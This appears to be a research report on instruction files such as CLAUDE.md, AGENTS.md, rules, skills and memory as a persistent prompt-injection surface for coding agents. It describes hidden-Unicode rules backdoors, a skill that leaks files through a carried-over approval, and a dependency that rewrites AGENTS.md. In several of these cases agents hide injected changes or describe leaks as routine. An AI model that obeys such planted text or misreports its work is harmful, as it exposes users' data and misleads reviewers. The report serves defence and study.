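# Persistent instruction files as an attack surface for coding agents

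## What instruction files are and how coding agents load them

Coding agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Cursor are language models that can read and edit files and run commands to carry out programming tasks. An instruction file is a text file with standing directions for such an agent, such as which command runs the tests, how the team names its variables, and what to check before calling a task finished. Developers write the directions once, and the agent receives them in every session afterward. This creates a security problem because the agent treats the text as coming from its user, so anyone who can write to the file can steer the agent for as long as the text stays there.

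### The model, the harness and the context

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent as a model combined with a harness, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and enforces permissions. The harness works in a loop. It sends text to the model, the model requests an action, such as opening a file or running tests, and the harness performs the action and appends the result to the text so the model can continue.

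The context is all the text the model processes at one time. It includes the system prompt (standing text from the maker of the harness), the user's request, the output of every tool call so far, and the instruction files. Each new session starts with a fresh context, so a correction that a developer typed in one session is lost in the next unless it is saved in an instruction file.

### From launch to first action

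According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, loads files named CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, before the developer types anything. It loads them from the broadest scope to the narrowest, starting with any file that the employer's administrators have installed for the whole machine, then the developer's personal file, which applies to every project, and then the project's own files. To find the project's files, Claude Code starts at the top of the file system and works down to the folder where the developer launched it, adding each CLAUDE.md on the way. It joins the texts end to end rather than replacing one with another.

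A line in one of these files can import another file, and the harness pastes in that file's text too, through up to four levels of imports. The harness also loads the start of MEMORY.md, an index of notes the agent wrote about the project in earlier sessions, stopping at 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first.

The developer then asks for a fix to the refund code, and the model starts by opening a file in the refunds subfolder. If that subfolder has its own CLAUDE.md, the harness adds it to the context. The harness also adds any rules the developer has tied to that file's type. So the agent can have more instructions after its first action than it had at launch, without further input from the user. In a very long session, Claude Code compacts the conversation to save space, then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk.

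Other harnesses freeze the instructions earlier. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex builds its chain of instructions once per run. It starts with a global file from the user's home folder, then adds one file per folder from the project root down to the working folder, up to a default total of 32 kibibytes. Users of GitHub Copilot's command-line version must restart or resume a session before an edited file takes effect. A changed file might therefore take effect minutes later or not until the next day.

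### The main kinds

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, popularized the rules file. Its current *Rules* page lists project, user and team rules, and labels the older single file at the project root "legacy". AGENTS.md is an attempt at a common format. According to Addy Osmani's *Lesson 15*, OpenAI, Amp, Google, Cursor and Factory agreed on the file name in August 2025, and the format passed to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025.

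OpenHands, an open-source agent, now calls its instruction files skills instead of microagents, though the old microagents folder still works. Several products now use the term "skill" for a packaged set of instructions for one kind of task, often with scripts. According to OpenHands' *Skills Overview*, an agent first loads a skill's name and short description, then the full instructions when a task matches the description, and the accompanying scripts and reference documents only when the task requires them.

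The table follows the makers' own documentation.

| Kind | Who writes it | Where it sits | When it loads | Reach | Which wins in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor rules | Developers, team administrators, or the agent on request | Project's `.cursor/rules` folder; user settings; team dashboard | Always, on a matching file, when the description seems relevant, or when the user mentions the rule | Team, project, user, file pattern | Team, then project, then user |
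| Copilot instructions | Developers; organization owners | Repository's `.github` folder; personal and organization settings | With each request; path-specific ones on a matching file | User, repository, path, organization | On the website: personal, path-specific, repository-wide, AGENTS.md, organization. Command line: no general order |
| AGENTS.md | Project maintainers, often with an agent's help | Project root and subfolders; for Codex also the home folder | At session start; in many products, subfolder files when work reaches them | Project or folder; for Codex also user | The file nearest to the edited code; the user's typed request beats all |
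| CLAUDE.md | Developers, administrators, or the agent on request | Project folder and those above it; home folder; a system folder | At launch; subfolder files when the agent works there | Machine, user, project, folder | No fixed winner; narrower scopes come later in the context |
| OpenHands microagents (now skills) | Maintainers and users | Old `.openhands/microagents` folder, still valid | Always if the file names no trigger; otherwise on a keyword | Project or user | The newer `.agents/skills` folder beats the old one |
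| Skills (as in OpenHands) | Developers, or strangers who publish them | One folder per skill, in the project, the home folder or a public registry | Description first, full text when relevant | Project, user, public | For skills of the same name: project, then user, then public |
| Memory files (as in Claude Code) | The agent; the user can edit them | A folder per project in the user's home folder | Start of the index at launch; other notes on demand | One project on one machine | Anthropic documents no order |

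Several coding agents read instruction files designed for other products. Cursor also reads CLAUDE.md, OpenHands can parse Cursor's old rules file, and GitHub accepts AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or Google's GEMINI.md as instructions for Copilot. Claude Code was the main agent that did not support AGENTS.md until 18 September 2026. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) gives that date. By default, Claude Code now reads AGENTS.md if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or any folder above it. A developer or an attacker can therefore use one file to instruct nearly every major agent.

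According to GitHub's documentation, when Copilot reviews a pull request (a proposed change to a repository), it takes its instructions and skills from the branch that contains the change. GitHub presents this as a way to test new instructions before merging them, but it also means that an instruction file can influence Copilot's review before anyone has accepted the file into the project.

### Automatic loading and mere mention

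*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the files in an agent's workspace by how they reach the model. The harness loads some at the start of every session, whatever the task. Others enter the context only if an instruction file refers to them and the agent chooses to open them. A typical example is a note on preferred software libraries, with a recommendation in the main file to read it before adding a new library.

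If a CLAUDE.md imports AGENTS.md with the @ sign, Claude Code loads the full text every time, but if it only recommends AGENTS.md in a plain sentence, the text is loaded only when the agent chooses to open the file. Dos Santos and colleagues list unexplained references among the common faults of instruction files, since agents often ignore a bare path or load a long document unnecessarily. An automatically loaded file is clearly the better target for an attacker. But a referenced file is still a risk, particularly if most tasks give the agent some reason to consult it, and a reviewer who checks only the main file will miss it.

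### What precedence amounts to

In some conflicts, the harness leaves one file out of the model's context. Codex loads at most one instruction file per folder, so it skips the ordinary AGENTS.md if the folder also has an override file. When two skills share a name, OpenHands loads only one.

In most conflicts, the model receives all the conflicting instructions. Cursor merges all the rules that apply, and GitHub supplies Copilot with every relevant set, so precedence is only an expectation about which text the model will favor. The two companies rank the sources in opposite orders, so an organization's security rule ranks highest in Cursor and lowest in Copilot on GitHub's website. Anthropic says Claude treats these files "as context, not enforced configuration", and may choose arbitrarily between two that disagree. For anything that must happen every time, the company points users to settings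 and hooks, which the harness enforces.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested conflicting instructions as part of an experiment with 1,650 Claude Code sessions. A CLAUDE.md asked for a fixed comment at the start of every function, and in some sessions an imported AGENTS.md prohibited such comments. The prohibition had no detectable effect on how often the agent added the comment, and the statistics favored "no effect" by at least ten to one. The test covered only one harmless instruction in one product, so the result may not generalize far, but it gives little reason to expect a cautious rule in a second file to cancel a bad one in the first.

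### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, a bug report or a comment in somebody else's code, instead of typing them as its user. For example, a user asks for a summary of a bug report, and the agent also follows instructions that a stranger wrote in it. Gadgil and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues with extending prompt injection from typed attacks to this form.

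The underlying problem is that a model receives its instructions and its data as a single sequence of text. Harnesses mark which parts came from the system prompt, the user and tools, and developers train models to give these sources different weight. But the markers are also text, and training makes the model respect them only most of the time. McMillan cites earlier experiments that found such instruction hierarchies unreliable. Filters and other added defenses have not solved the problem either. According to a summary by Gadgil and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 published defenses against prompt injection and related attacks, with success rates above 90%, by adapting the attack to each defense.

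Instruction files make prompt injection worse because the harness presents them to the model as instructions, whereas it can label a fetched web page as tool output. Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message, OpenHands puts AGENTS.md in the system prompt, and Cursor describes its rules as "system-level instructions". Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would therefore obey a hostile AGENTS.md. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* makes the same observation about Codex, which treats these files as trusted context by design. This trust is reasonable as long as the user, or someone the user relies on, wrote every line.

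### A comparison with stored cross-site scripting

Web security faced a similar problem two decades earlier. Web pages can contain scripts, small programs that the visitor's browser runs. The browser gives a script the powers of the site that delivered it, so a script from a bank's page can act within the visitor's bank account. The browser cannot distinguish a script written by the bank's programmers from one that an outsider inserted into the page. Inserting an outsider's script into a trusted page is called cross-site scripting.

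In a reflected cross-site scripting attack, the attacker hides a script in a link. When a victim clicks the link, the vulnerable site copies part of it into the page it sends back, and the script runs. Each run requires another click. In a stored attack, the attacker puts the script in something the site saves, such as a comment under an article. The site then serves the script to everyone who opens the article until somebody deletes the comment.

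Gadgil and colleagues liken ordinary indirect prompt injection to reflected cross-site scripting, and a planted instruction file to stored cross-site scripting. A hostile web page affects an agent only during tasks in which the agent visits it. A hostile line in a CLAUDE.md file is present in every session that loads the file, including sessions on unrelated tasks months later, without further action by the attacker. If the file is in a shared repository, everyone who downloads the project gets the line too.

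The comparison is imperfect because planted instructions work less reliably than stored scripts but are harder to defend against. A browser runs a stored script every time, whereas a model may refuse a planted instruction or fail to act on it. Experiments in *Bad Memory* and elsewhere show that the rates vary greatly between models. Web developers can reliably prevent the attack by encoding a visitor's comment so that the browser displays it as text instead of running it. Nobody has an equivalent for language models, and an instruction file could hardly use one anyway, since its purpose is to influence what the agent does.

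### How many projects use them

The best recent count comes from Zarzycki, who on 16 October 2026 collected all 22,854 public GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), recent activity and one of thirteen main programming languages. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the root folder. The share was 23.2% in the least popular tier and 59.6% among the 89 repositories with the most stars. It ranged from 13.0% for C projects to 40.8% for TypeScript projects. Including other formats, such as Cursor rules, raises the total only to 29.1%. The AGENTS.md home page gives an undated figure of more than 60,000 open-source projects. Neither count covers private company code or the personal files on developers' own machines.

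Many hands write these files, some of them automated:

- About a quarter of the 106,279 commits (recorded changes) that touched an instruction file bore the mark of an AI agent. Not every tool leaves a mark, so the true share is probably higher.
- In 1.6% of the projects a programming framework or tool had inserted its own block of text. The development server of Next.js, a popular web framework, did so in 44 projects.
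- In 3.4%, at least one paragraph matched, word for word, the files of two or more other owners.

The median project had 818 words of instructions. Almost all projects had rules, and 79.3% had rules about how the agent itself should behave, rather than about the code. About 74% of the directives gave no reason, so a reviewer can't treat a missing reason as a sign that a directive is illegitimate.

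People also may not read instruction files closely. Dos Santos and colleagues examined 383 pull requests that had changed the instruction files of 100 popular projects, and only 17 contained a substantive human discussion of the files. Reviewers may have read the files without commenting, but the same study found that 42% of the files were too long and 62% repeated rules that automatic checkers already enforce. This suggests that people add text to the files without removing much.

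### What they are worth to developers

Not loading instruction files would be the obvious defense if they were useless, and the evidence that they help is more mixed than their popularity implies. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) tested several agents and models on real software issues, using both model-generated files and files written by the projects' developers. The files did not generally raise the share of tasks solved, and they increased the cost of running the model by more than 20% on average. General overviews of the repository, which model providers recommend including, did not help.

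Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with a smaller, tightly controlled test. Codex attempted 17 tasks from three Python projects, and Claude Code attempted 15 of them, for a total of 288 scored runs. A run passed only if its code satisfied tests that the agent had never seen. Claude Code passed 53.3% of runs without any instruction file and 55.6% with the full file in its context. Codex passed 58.8% without the file and 56.9% with it. Khatri found that in the near misses, the agents had mostly failed at the programming itself, with errors such as a subtle bug in an optimization or the wrong design for renewing a login. A file about the project's conventions would not have prevented these failures. The sample was small, and Khatri calculated that the design would have detected even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time, so it could have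 missed a moderate benefit.

The benefit of instruction files may lie in efficiency rather than task success. One of Khatri's projects had an AGENTS.md with a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per task without the file and 2.44 times with it, and finished about a quarter sooner with the file. This is weak evidence, because Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards, on five tasks, and Codex showed no such gain. It is consistent, though, with a finding by Lulla and colleagues, reported by Khatri, that Codex ran for less time and produced less output when an AGENTS.md was present.

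Developers also use the files to get code written the way they prefer, which pass-or-fail tests barely measure. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 160 rule changes in projects that use AI code editors. After a change, the share of code and other project material that complied with the rule rose from 49.14% to 72.13%. The study observed project histories and was not an experiment, so part of that rise may come from developers cleaning up the code at the same time. In the accompanying survey of 99 developers, 77.78% said they edit rules to correct the AI's mistakes. Gloaguen likewise found that agents follow the instructions in these files well, and judged them useful for nonstandard practices.

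Developers use instruction files because agents obey them, and an attacker needs the same obedience. Claude Code has a setting that limits it to the organization's managed instructions, and GitHub lets users disable a repository's instructions for Copilot. Gloaguen's results suggest that many projects could cut the overviews from their files without losing anything. But a team that turned the files off altogether would go back to typing the same corrections into every session, and few would accept that permanently for the sake of safety.

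## Repositories, shared rules and skills that arrive with hostile instructions

An attacker can get text into an instruction file without access to the developer's machine by writing the file and waiting for the developer to fetch it. Developers routinely clone repositories (download a working copy), fork them (make their own copy to develop separately), merge pull requests from strangers, paste in rules files that somebody recommended, and install skills. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes the exchange of rules, prompts and skills as a "massive supply chain attack surface". A supply chain attack tampers with something the victim obtains from others. In this case, the hostile text is in place before the agent's first session, and the harness loads it just as it would load the developer's own instructions.

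### The Rules File Backdoor

The best-known demonstration came from Pillar Security, an AI security company. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025), published on 18 March, describes an attack that the company named the Rules File Backdoor. The researchers wrote a rules file for Cursor that looked like ordinary advice on writing web pages but also contained instructions in invisible characters. These instructions told the assistant to add a script from an outside site to the pages it generated, and not to mention the addition in its replies.

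The researchers then asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page. The page loaded the outside script, but the agent's reply did not mention it. GitHub Copilot did the same, according to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*. The script would have run in the browsers of people who visited the finished website. Karliner adds that a rules file could also lead an assistant to choose weak encryption or write code that leaks database passwords, but the researchers demonstrated neither. The post shows that the attack can work, but it gives no number of trials, so readers can't tell how often it succeeds.

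Hostile instructions in a shared repository reach everyone who works in it, and Karliner found that they often survive forking. A fork copies the whole repository, including the rules file and the invisible characters in it. If the original project later deletes the hostile text, a fork keeps it until the fork's owner brings in the deletion. A rules file pasted from a forum is harder to correct because it has no link to its source. Karliner names forums, pull requests to popular projects and starter templates as likely routes for hostile instructions.

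### Text that people cannot see

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters that most screens don't display. They mark a change of direction between English and Arabic text, for example, or join several emoji into one. The harness sends the model all the characters in a file, including the invisible ones, so the model receives text that the developer never saw. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, a 2024 post on a security research blog, suggests that models can interpret such text because their training data contained some of it.

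Karliner reports that the hidden text was also invisible to people reviewing pull requests on GitHub, so a careful reviewer could have read every visible line and approved the file. Karliner adds that the problem affected a public collection where developers share Cursor rules. GitHub (2025) has since added a warning for files that contain hidden text.

Whether a model acts on such text is a separate matter. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models trivia questions that contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer, and graded 8,308 outputs. The results depended mostly on whether the model could run code and whether it had been told how to decode the hidden text:

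- With neither, the models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time.
- With a tool for running code but no hint, the rate was between 0% and 11%.
- With the tool and full decoding instructions, it reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding.

So an invisible instruction on its own was a rather weak attack on these models, weaker than Pillar's videos suggest. This result may not hold for coding agents, which can nearly always run code. Graves also placed the text in a question rather than in an instruction file, where the harness would have presented it as coming from a trusted source, and the hidden instruction asked only for a wrong trivia answer.

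Products also change quickly. In February 2026, Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* described how the blog's author added an invisible instruction to a copy of an OpenAI skill. With auto-approval on, which lets the agent run commands without asking each time, Claude Code obeyed the instruction and ran a command. When the author repeated the test on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the hidden text and refused. Anthropic's chat website still had no such protection for skills at about that time. The author also scanned two public collections of skills and found some invisible characters, mostly in emoji, but nothing that looked like hidden instructions.

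Invisible characters are probably the easiest part of the problem to fix, because a program can search for them without judging what the text means.

### Who should have checked the file

Pillar reported the attack to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied the next day that it was investigating, and on 6 March it said that the risk was its users' responsibility. After Pillar sent a more detailed explanation, Cursor repeated on 8 March that this was not a vulnerability on its side. Pillar wrote to GitHub on 12 March, and GitHub replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting the suggestions that Copilot generates.

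Cursor's reply concerned the rules file, while GitHub's concerned the generated code and did not address who should check the rules. Both positions have some merit. Cursor cannot know which rules a team wants, and a developer who reads a short web page before using it has a fair chance of noticing a script from an unknown site.

Still, Cursor asked its users to check text that their tools did not display. GitHub relied on developers to find a change that the assistant had not mentioned when describing its work, which becomes harder as agents write more code at a time. GitHub's website had also hidden the text from reviewers. Its warning appeared on 1 May, seven weeks after its reply, and the notice refers readers to Pillar's research. GitHub thereby accepted some of the responsibility that its first answer had left with users. Karliner advises giving rules files the same scrutiny as executable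 code.

### A file that looks like documentation

In December 2025 a second company, Prompt Security, published a demonstration that relied less on concealment. It used VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, with GitHub Copilot as the agent. By default, VS Code added the text of a repository's AGENTS.md to every chat request (Abutbul, 2025, *When Your Repo Starts Talking*). The researchers prepared a repository whose AGENTS.md resembled harmless notes on the team's workflow. When a developer opened the repository and asked Copilot a routine question, the agent summarized internal project material, emailed it to an outside address, and presented this to the developer as a security check.

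The file accompanied every message, so it did not matter what the developer typed. Abutbul says even a single letter was enough, and stresses that developers habitually review text files like this one casually, as documentation, and do not expect them to have authority over a tool.

Abutbul's dramatic presentation obscures the conditions the attack required. The agent needed an email tool, so this version would have failed against a developer who had not connected one. Abutbul also does not discuss VS Code's protection for unfamiliar folders. According to VS Code's *Workspace Trust*, a new folder now opens in Restricted Mode, which disables agents until the user trusts the folder. With Restricted Mode on, the developer in the demonstration would have had to trust the repository before the attack could work.

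Abutbul also argues that the AGENTS.md format encourages unattended agents, citing its list of frequently asked questions. The relevant entry, as reproduced in Mintlify's *What file name should I use?*, covers only whether an agent will automatically run the testing commands listed in the file, and the answer is yes. This doesn't endorse unattended agents in general, but it does mean that whoever writes an AGENTS.md file can, by design, choose commands for somebody else's agent to run.

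### Skills, and an approval that carried over

Users often install skills from strangers. Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025), in *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, took a skill that Anthropic had published for editing PowerPoint presentations. They added one line that directed the agent to an extra script in the skill's folder. The script uploaded the finished presentation to an outside server. Then they asked Claude Code to change a slide.

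Claude Code has a safeguard against this sort of thing, because it asks before it runs commands. The way the safeguard failed is the most useful part of the study:

1. Claude Code asked for permission to use the skill, and the researchers agreed.
2. To edit the slide, it needed to run ordinary commands in Python, a programming language. It asked for permission, and the researchers chose the option to allow the action and not be asked again.
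3. The added script was also a Python command. In most cases the earlier approval covered it, and the presentation left the machine without another question.

In its final summary, Claude Code described the upload as a routine step. The researchers had approved editing a slide, but the harness had recorded permission for a type of command. The second approval wasn't careless by ordinary standards. A single edit produces several such requests, and people choose "don't ask again" because they are repetitive and nearly always harmless.

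On Claude's website, the system blocked the same skill's upload because it allowed outgoing connections only to services that distribute software packages. The researchers then changed the attack so that Claude's reply included a link containing a password from the slides. The password would leak if the user made the further mistake of opening the link. The limit on network connections, which did not depend on anyone's judgment in the moment, stopped the first version of the attack when the approval prompts had not.

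Schmotz and colleagues explicitly assume that the user does not check every line of the skill and its scripts, and accepts the "don't ask again" option. Both assumptions seem realistic. Skills can be long and can refer to further files, and some of their users are not programmers. Users also choose a skill by its name and description, and ramimac.me's *Spooky Skills* points out that the instructions inside can do something completely different. However, Schmotz and colleagues do not report a success rate, and both products they tested came from the same company.

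The researchers point out that defenses which look for instructions hidden in data don't help with a skill, because it consists entirely of instructions. A follow-up paper, *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), adds that the same instruction may be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. For example, sharing a summary with the team is fine when the agent is editing internal documentation, but it is a leak when the agent is working with passwords. A scanner that checks only the skill cannot distinguish the two cases. Anthropic's documentation, which *Spooky Skills* quotes, recommends using skills "only from trusted sources", which is reasonable but leaves users to decide which sources to trust.

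### How many agents accept a project's rules

Each of these demonstrations involved one or two products. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents, which they left unnamed because they were still reporting faults to the makers. They intercepted the text that the agents sent to their models and studied the agents' code, reverse-engineering the programs whose source was not public.

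All eight agents kept rules files in the workspace, the folder the developer has open, and added the files' text to the prompt. Seven did this without notifying the user. Lee and colleagues classify attacks through these files as direct prompt injection, a term usually reserved for text that an attacker types, because the harness inserts the rules in the same place as legitimate instructions.

Memory files were less exposed. Only three of the agents had a memory feature, and two of those stored memory outside the workspace, where the contents of a cloned repository could not reach it. A hostile repository could supply its own memory to the third agent, but only after a further action by the user, who would also have had a chance to notice.

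The difference comes from what the files are for. Memory belongs to one person, so an agent can store it in that person's home folder. A team's rules have to be in the project's repository, or each member would need a separate copy, but this also lets a repository supply rules written by a stranger. Makers could have their agents notify the user whenever a project supplies rules, as one of the eight agents did, without losing that convenience.

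Lee and colleagues combined hostile text with other faults, mostly in how the agents asked for approval, to run commands of their choice on five of the eight without the user's consent. The rules files alone were not enough. All the results date from 2025, and because the agents are anonymous, outsiders can't tell which have changed since.

### Was a stranger's repository always dangerous?

Lee and colleagues concede that malicious workspaces are a long-known threat to code editors and that the threat assumes a relatively strong attacker. A skeptic could go further and argue that anyone who builds or tests a downloaded project runs its author's code with the full permissions of their own account, so an attacker whose victim is about to do that doesn't need to manipulate a language model.

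Even before coding agents, opening a folder could be enough to run hostile code. Code editors have long let projects define tasks, which are commands that the editor runs for the developer, and VS Code introduced Workspace Trust to stop such commands from running automatically in unfamiliar projects. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) showed that Cursor, which is built on VS Code's features, left Workspace Trust off by default. A malicious repository could therefore run code as soon as someone opened the folder, without a confirmation prompt or any involvement from the model. For a developer who was going to run the project anyway, a hostile AGENTS.md adds fairly little to the danger.

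The objection is weaker for people who only want to read the code. Careful developers used to read a stranger's code before deciding whether to run it, but reading it through an agent is riskier. Suppose a developer downloads a project and asks an agent whether it is safe. In many products, the harness will have given the model the project's instruction file before the agent opens any code. The agent can also run commands and send data, so it may act on the file while the developer believes they are still only reading. People have everyday reasons to open a stranger's project with an agent. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) mentions a take-home interview, an open-source project that needs debugging and a sample application from a new vendor.

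Hostile instructions work less reliably than hostile code, but they are harder to recognize. *Skill-Inject* notes that malicious text in plain language gets past standard security scanners, which look for dangerous code. Human reviewers seldom make up for this, judging by how rarely dos Santos and colleagues found substantive discussion of instruction files in pull requests. A victim who finds a malicious script can delete the project, but code that an agent wrote under a hostile rule can outlast the repository, because it looks like the developer's own work and may already be part of a product. Published rules files and skills also often arrive without a project around them, so developers seldom think of the old warning about running a stranger's code.

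Editors' protections for unfamiliar folders were built around code. VS Code's Restricted Mode stops an agent from reading a hostile AGENTS.md only by disabling the agent. Someone who downloaded the project to work on it with an agent will eventually have to trust the folder, and VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns that trust "doesn't certify that every result or action is safe". VS Code's security guide advises users to check the project's executable configuration before trusting it, including tasks, hooks (commands that the harness runs when a given event occurs) and the commands that start MCP servers, which supply agents with extra tools. The guide's list does not include instruction files. VS Code also remembers which folders the user has trusted, and trusting a parent folder extends trust to everything inside it. A hostile line that arrives months later in a merged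 pull request would therefore land in a folder that the user has already approved.

Cursor still leaves workspace trust off by default, and its documentation warns that restricted mode breaks the AI features. For untrusted repositories, it recommends a basic text editor. This is sound advice, but a developer who chose Cursor for its agent will be tempted to ignore it. An agent could also keep working while the harness blocks the project from influencing it. IBM's coding agent, Bob, does some of this. According to IBM's *Workspace trust*, Bob still runs in an untrusted folder, but it doesn't load the project's settings or connect to its MCP servers, and it asks the user before every use of a tool, whatever they have approved elsewhere.

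## Instruction files rewritten by a dependency or by the agent itself

An AGENTS.md file can become hostile even after a developer has checked every file in the project, because other programs on the machine can change it. A package that the project depends on can rewrite it, since the package's code usually runs with the developer's permissions. The coding agent can also rewrite it after reading hostile text elsewhere. An attacker who works through the agent can start by placing text where the agent will look, without first running code on the victim's machine.

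### A library that wrote AGENTS.md

Most software projects use packages written by other people, called dependencies, and building or testing a project often runs code from these packages. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, wrote a malicious library in the Go programming language and a small program that used it to print a greeting. The team then asked Codex to change the greeting. Codex worked in an isolated environment and had no internet access.

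1. Codex built the program, which ran the library's code.
2. The library checked whether it was inside Codex's environment. Anywhere else, it would have behaved like a normal library.
3. The library wrote a new AGENTS.md into the project.
4. Codex followed the new file. It added a five-minute delay to the start of the program, with a comment meant to keep AI summarizers from reporting it.
5. The summary of the resulting pull request did not mention the delay.

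The delay was a harmless stand-in for a worse change. The code NVIDIA published still has the old greeting, so Codex had not done what the developer asked, and anyone who ran the program would have noticed. The cause would have been harder to find because the new AGENTS.md was untracked, meaning it was not yet part of the project history that Git records. A reviewer would see the delay in the pull request but not the file that caused it.

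### What the file adds for someone who can already run code

NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 24 July, OpenAI asked how much risk the attack added beyond that of any compromised dependency, and whether reviewers would see the change in the diff, which shows line by line what a pull request alters. NVIDIA answered that the agent lets an attack adapt to its surroundings, and that manual review of diffs has limits. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack does not significantly raise the risk beyond what compromised dependencies and existing services for calling language models already allow, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment.

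OpenAI is right about what the attacker can do at the moment of the attack. A malicious package on a developer's machine can copy passwords, edit the source code and install a program that starts with the computer, and none of this depends on a model that might refuse. OpenAI also answers much of NVIDIA's point about adaptation by mentioning language-model services. An agent can fit a malicious change to code that the attacker has never seen, which a fixed script does badly, but malicious software could get the same help by sending the code to a model over the internet. That would have been difficult in NVIDIA's scenario, where the agent's environment was offline and the library used the only model it could reach.

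The instruction file matters more for what happens afterward, because the library's code was confined to an isolated environment but the agent's pull request would leave it, with a reassuring summary from a tool the team trusts. The library could have edited the source code directly, but Codex might then have noticed the edit or described it in the summary.

On a developer's own machine, the file can also outlast the package. Someone who discovers a malicious package will remove it and change their passwords, but neither step changes AGENTS.md. If anyone has committed the file by then, colleagues receive it too. Conventional malware can also leave things behind, but people cleaning up after it know to check startup programs, while few would think to reread a file about coding conventions.

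So OpenAI had good reason not to treat the attack as a flaw in Codex, but its reply doesn't justify leaving instruction files out of the cleanup after a bad dependency.

### From one project to every project

NVIDIA's library changed one project in a temporary environment. Researchers at Cisco targeted Claude Code's memory files and showed that a package could reach much further on a developer's own machine.

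The attack began when the user asked Claude Code to set up a repository. Claude Code offered to install the packages the repository required, and the user approved the command and accepted the trust dialog. The packages came through npm, the standard JavaScript package manager, which lets a package run its own script during installation. That script overwrote the memory file of every project. It also changed the user's global settings to add a hook that ran before each prompt and put its output into the context. It then changed the command line's startup settings so that Claude Code's memory would switch back on if the user had disabled it.

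The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a fixed phrase, and Claude Code followed it on every prompt. Then they planted bad security advice and asked where to store an API key. Claude Code recommended putting it directly in the source code, where everyone with access to the repository could read it. It also advised against the usual safe alternatives and gave no warning.

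The fixed phrase does not confirm Cisco's conclusion that Claude Code treated memory as a system-level instruction, because a model will often follow a harmless style request whatever its source. The script's hook could also add text to every prompt, so it is hard to tell how much the memory files contributed. The advice about the API key is better evidence because the model departed from practices it would normally recommend, though Cisco does not report the number of trials for this result.

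The version of Claude Code that Cisco tested put memory into the system prompt. Anthropic stopped this in version 2.1.50, which lowered the authority of the memory text. The patch is only partial, because scripts and other software can still write to the memory files, and the harness still loads them in each session. Cisco says only that the change "significantly reduces" the problem.

Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user and any script running as that user, and that such scripts are meant to be able to change settings and memories. It holds users responsible for checking the dependencies they install. OpenAI takes essentially the same position. The argument for both is strong, because a harness that runs with the user's rights can hardly protect its files from other software with the same rights. However, Claude Code itself had proposed the installation. The user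 approved a routine setup step for one project, and it changed the agent's behavior in all of them.

In an April 2026 interview with Help Net Security, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco's Idan Habler described MemoryTrap, an attack in which one poisoned memory could spread to other users and to subagents (helpers that an agent starts for part of a job).

### How the agent becomes the writer

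If an agent copies text from a hostile web page into an instruction file, the attack persists beyond that session. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, from OWASP, a nonprofit that catalogs software security risks, treats carrying untrusted input forward this way as a separate risk.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, call the general problem context privilege escalation. They describe each source of text as a triple, S = (s, ρ, σ):

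- s is the text itself.
- ρ is its role, the level of authority at which the harness presents it. OpenAI's models have five roles, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant and tool.
- σ is its scope, which can be a single session, a project, or everything the user does with the agent.

Suppose the attacker controls source 1, and the agent copies its text, possibly reworded, into source 2. If ρ₁ < ρ₂, the text gains authority, which Li and colleagues call message-role escalation. If σ₁ < σ₂, the text applies more widely or lasts longer, which they call cross-scope escalation. Copying text from a web page into a project's AGENTS.md does both. The web page's text entered in the tool role and would have lasted one session. Once in the file, it enters every later session in that project, in the user role in Codex and in the system role in several other agents, such as Cline and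 OpenCode. The Biba integrity model, from the 1970s, prohibits this kind of upward write.

The escalation is possible because the harness assigns a role based on where the text is stored, not who wrote it. A similar problem can arise without any file. According to Vaughan (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, He and colleagues found that harnesses sometimes place tool output in a user-level message or in a subagent's system prompt. The record of where the text came from is then lost.

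Li and colleagues examined twelve harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, with a program that used a language model to look for sources in their code. To check what it found, the program planted a random marker in each source and watched for it in the requests sent to the model. This confirmed 282 sources, of which 183 entered the context in the system role. The program then listed every pair in which text could move to a higher role or a wider scope, 1,761 in all, and tested each of these routes in two rounds:

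1. The agent read an instruction in the less trusted source that asked it to write to the more trusted one. The program then deleted the original instruction.
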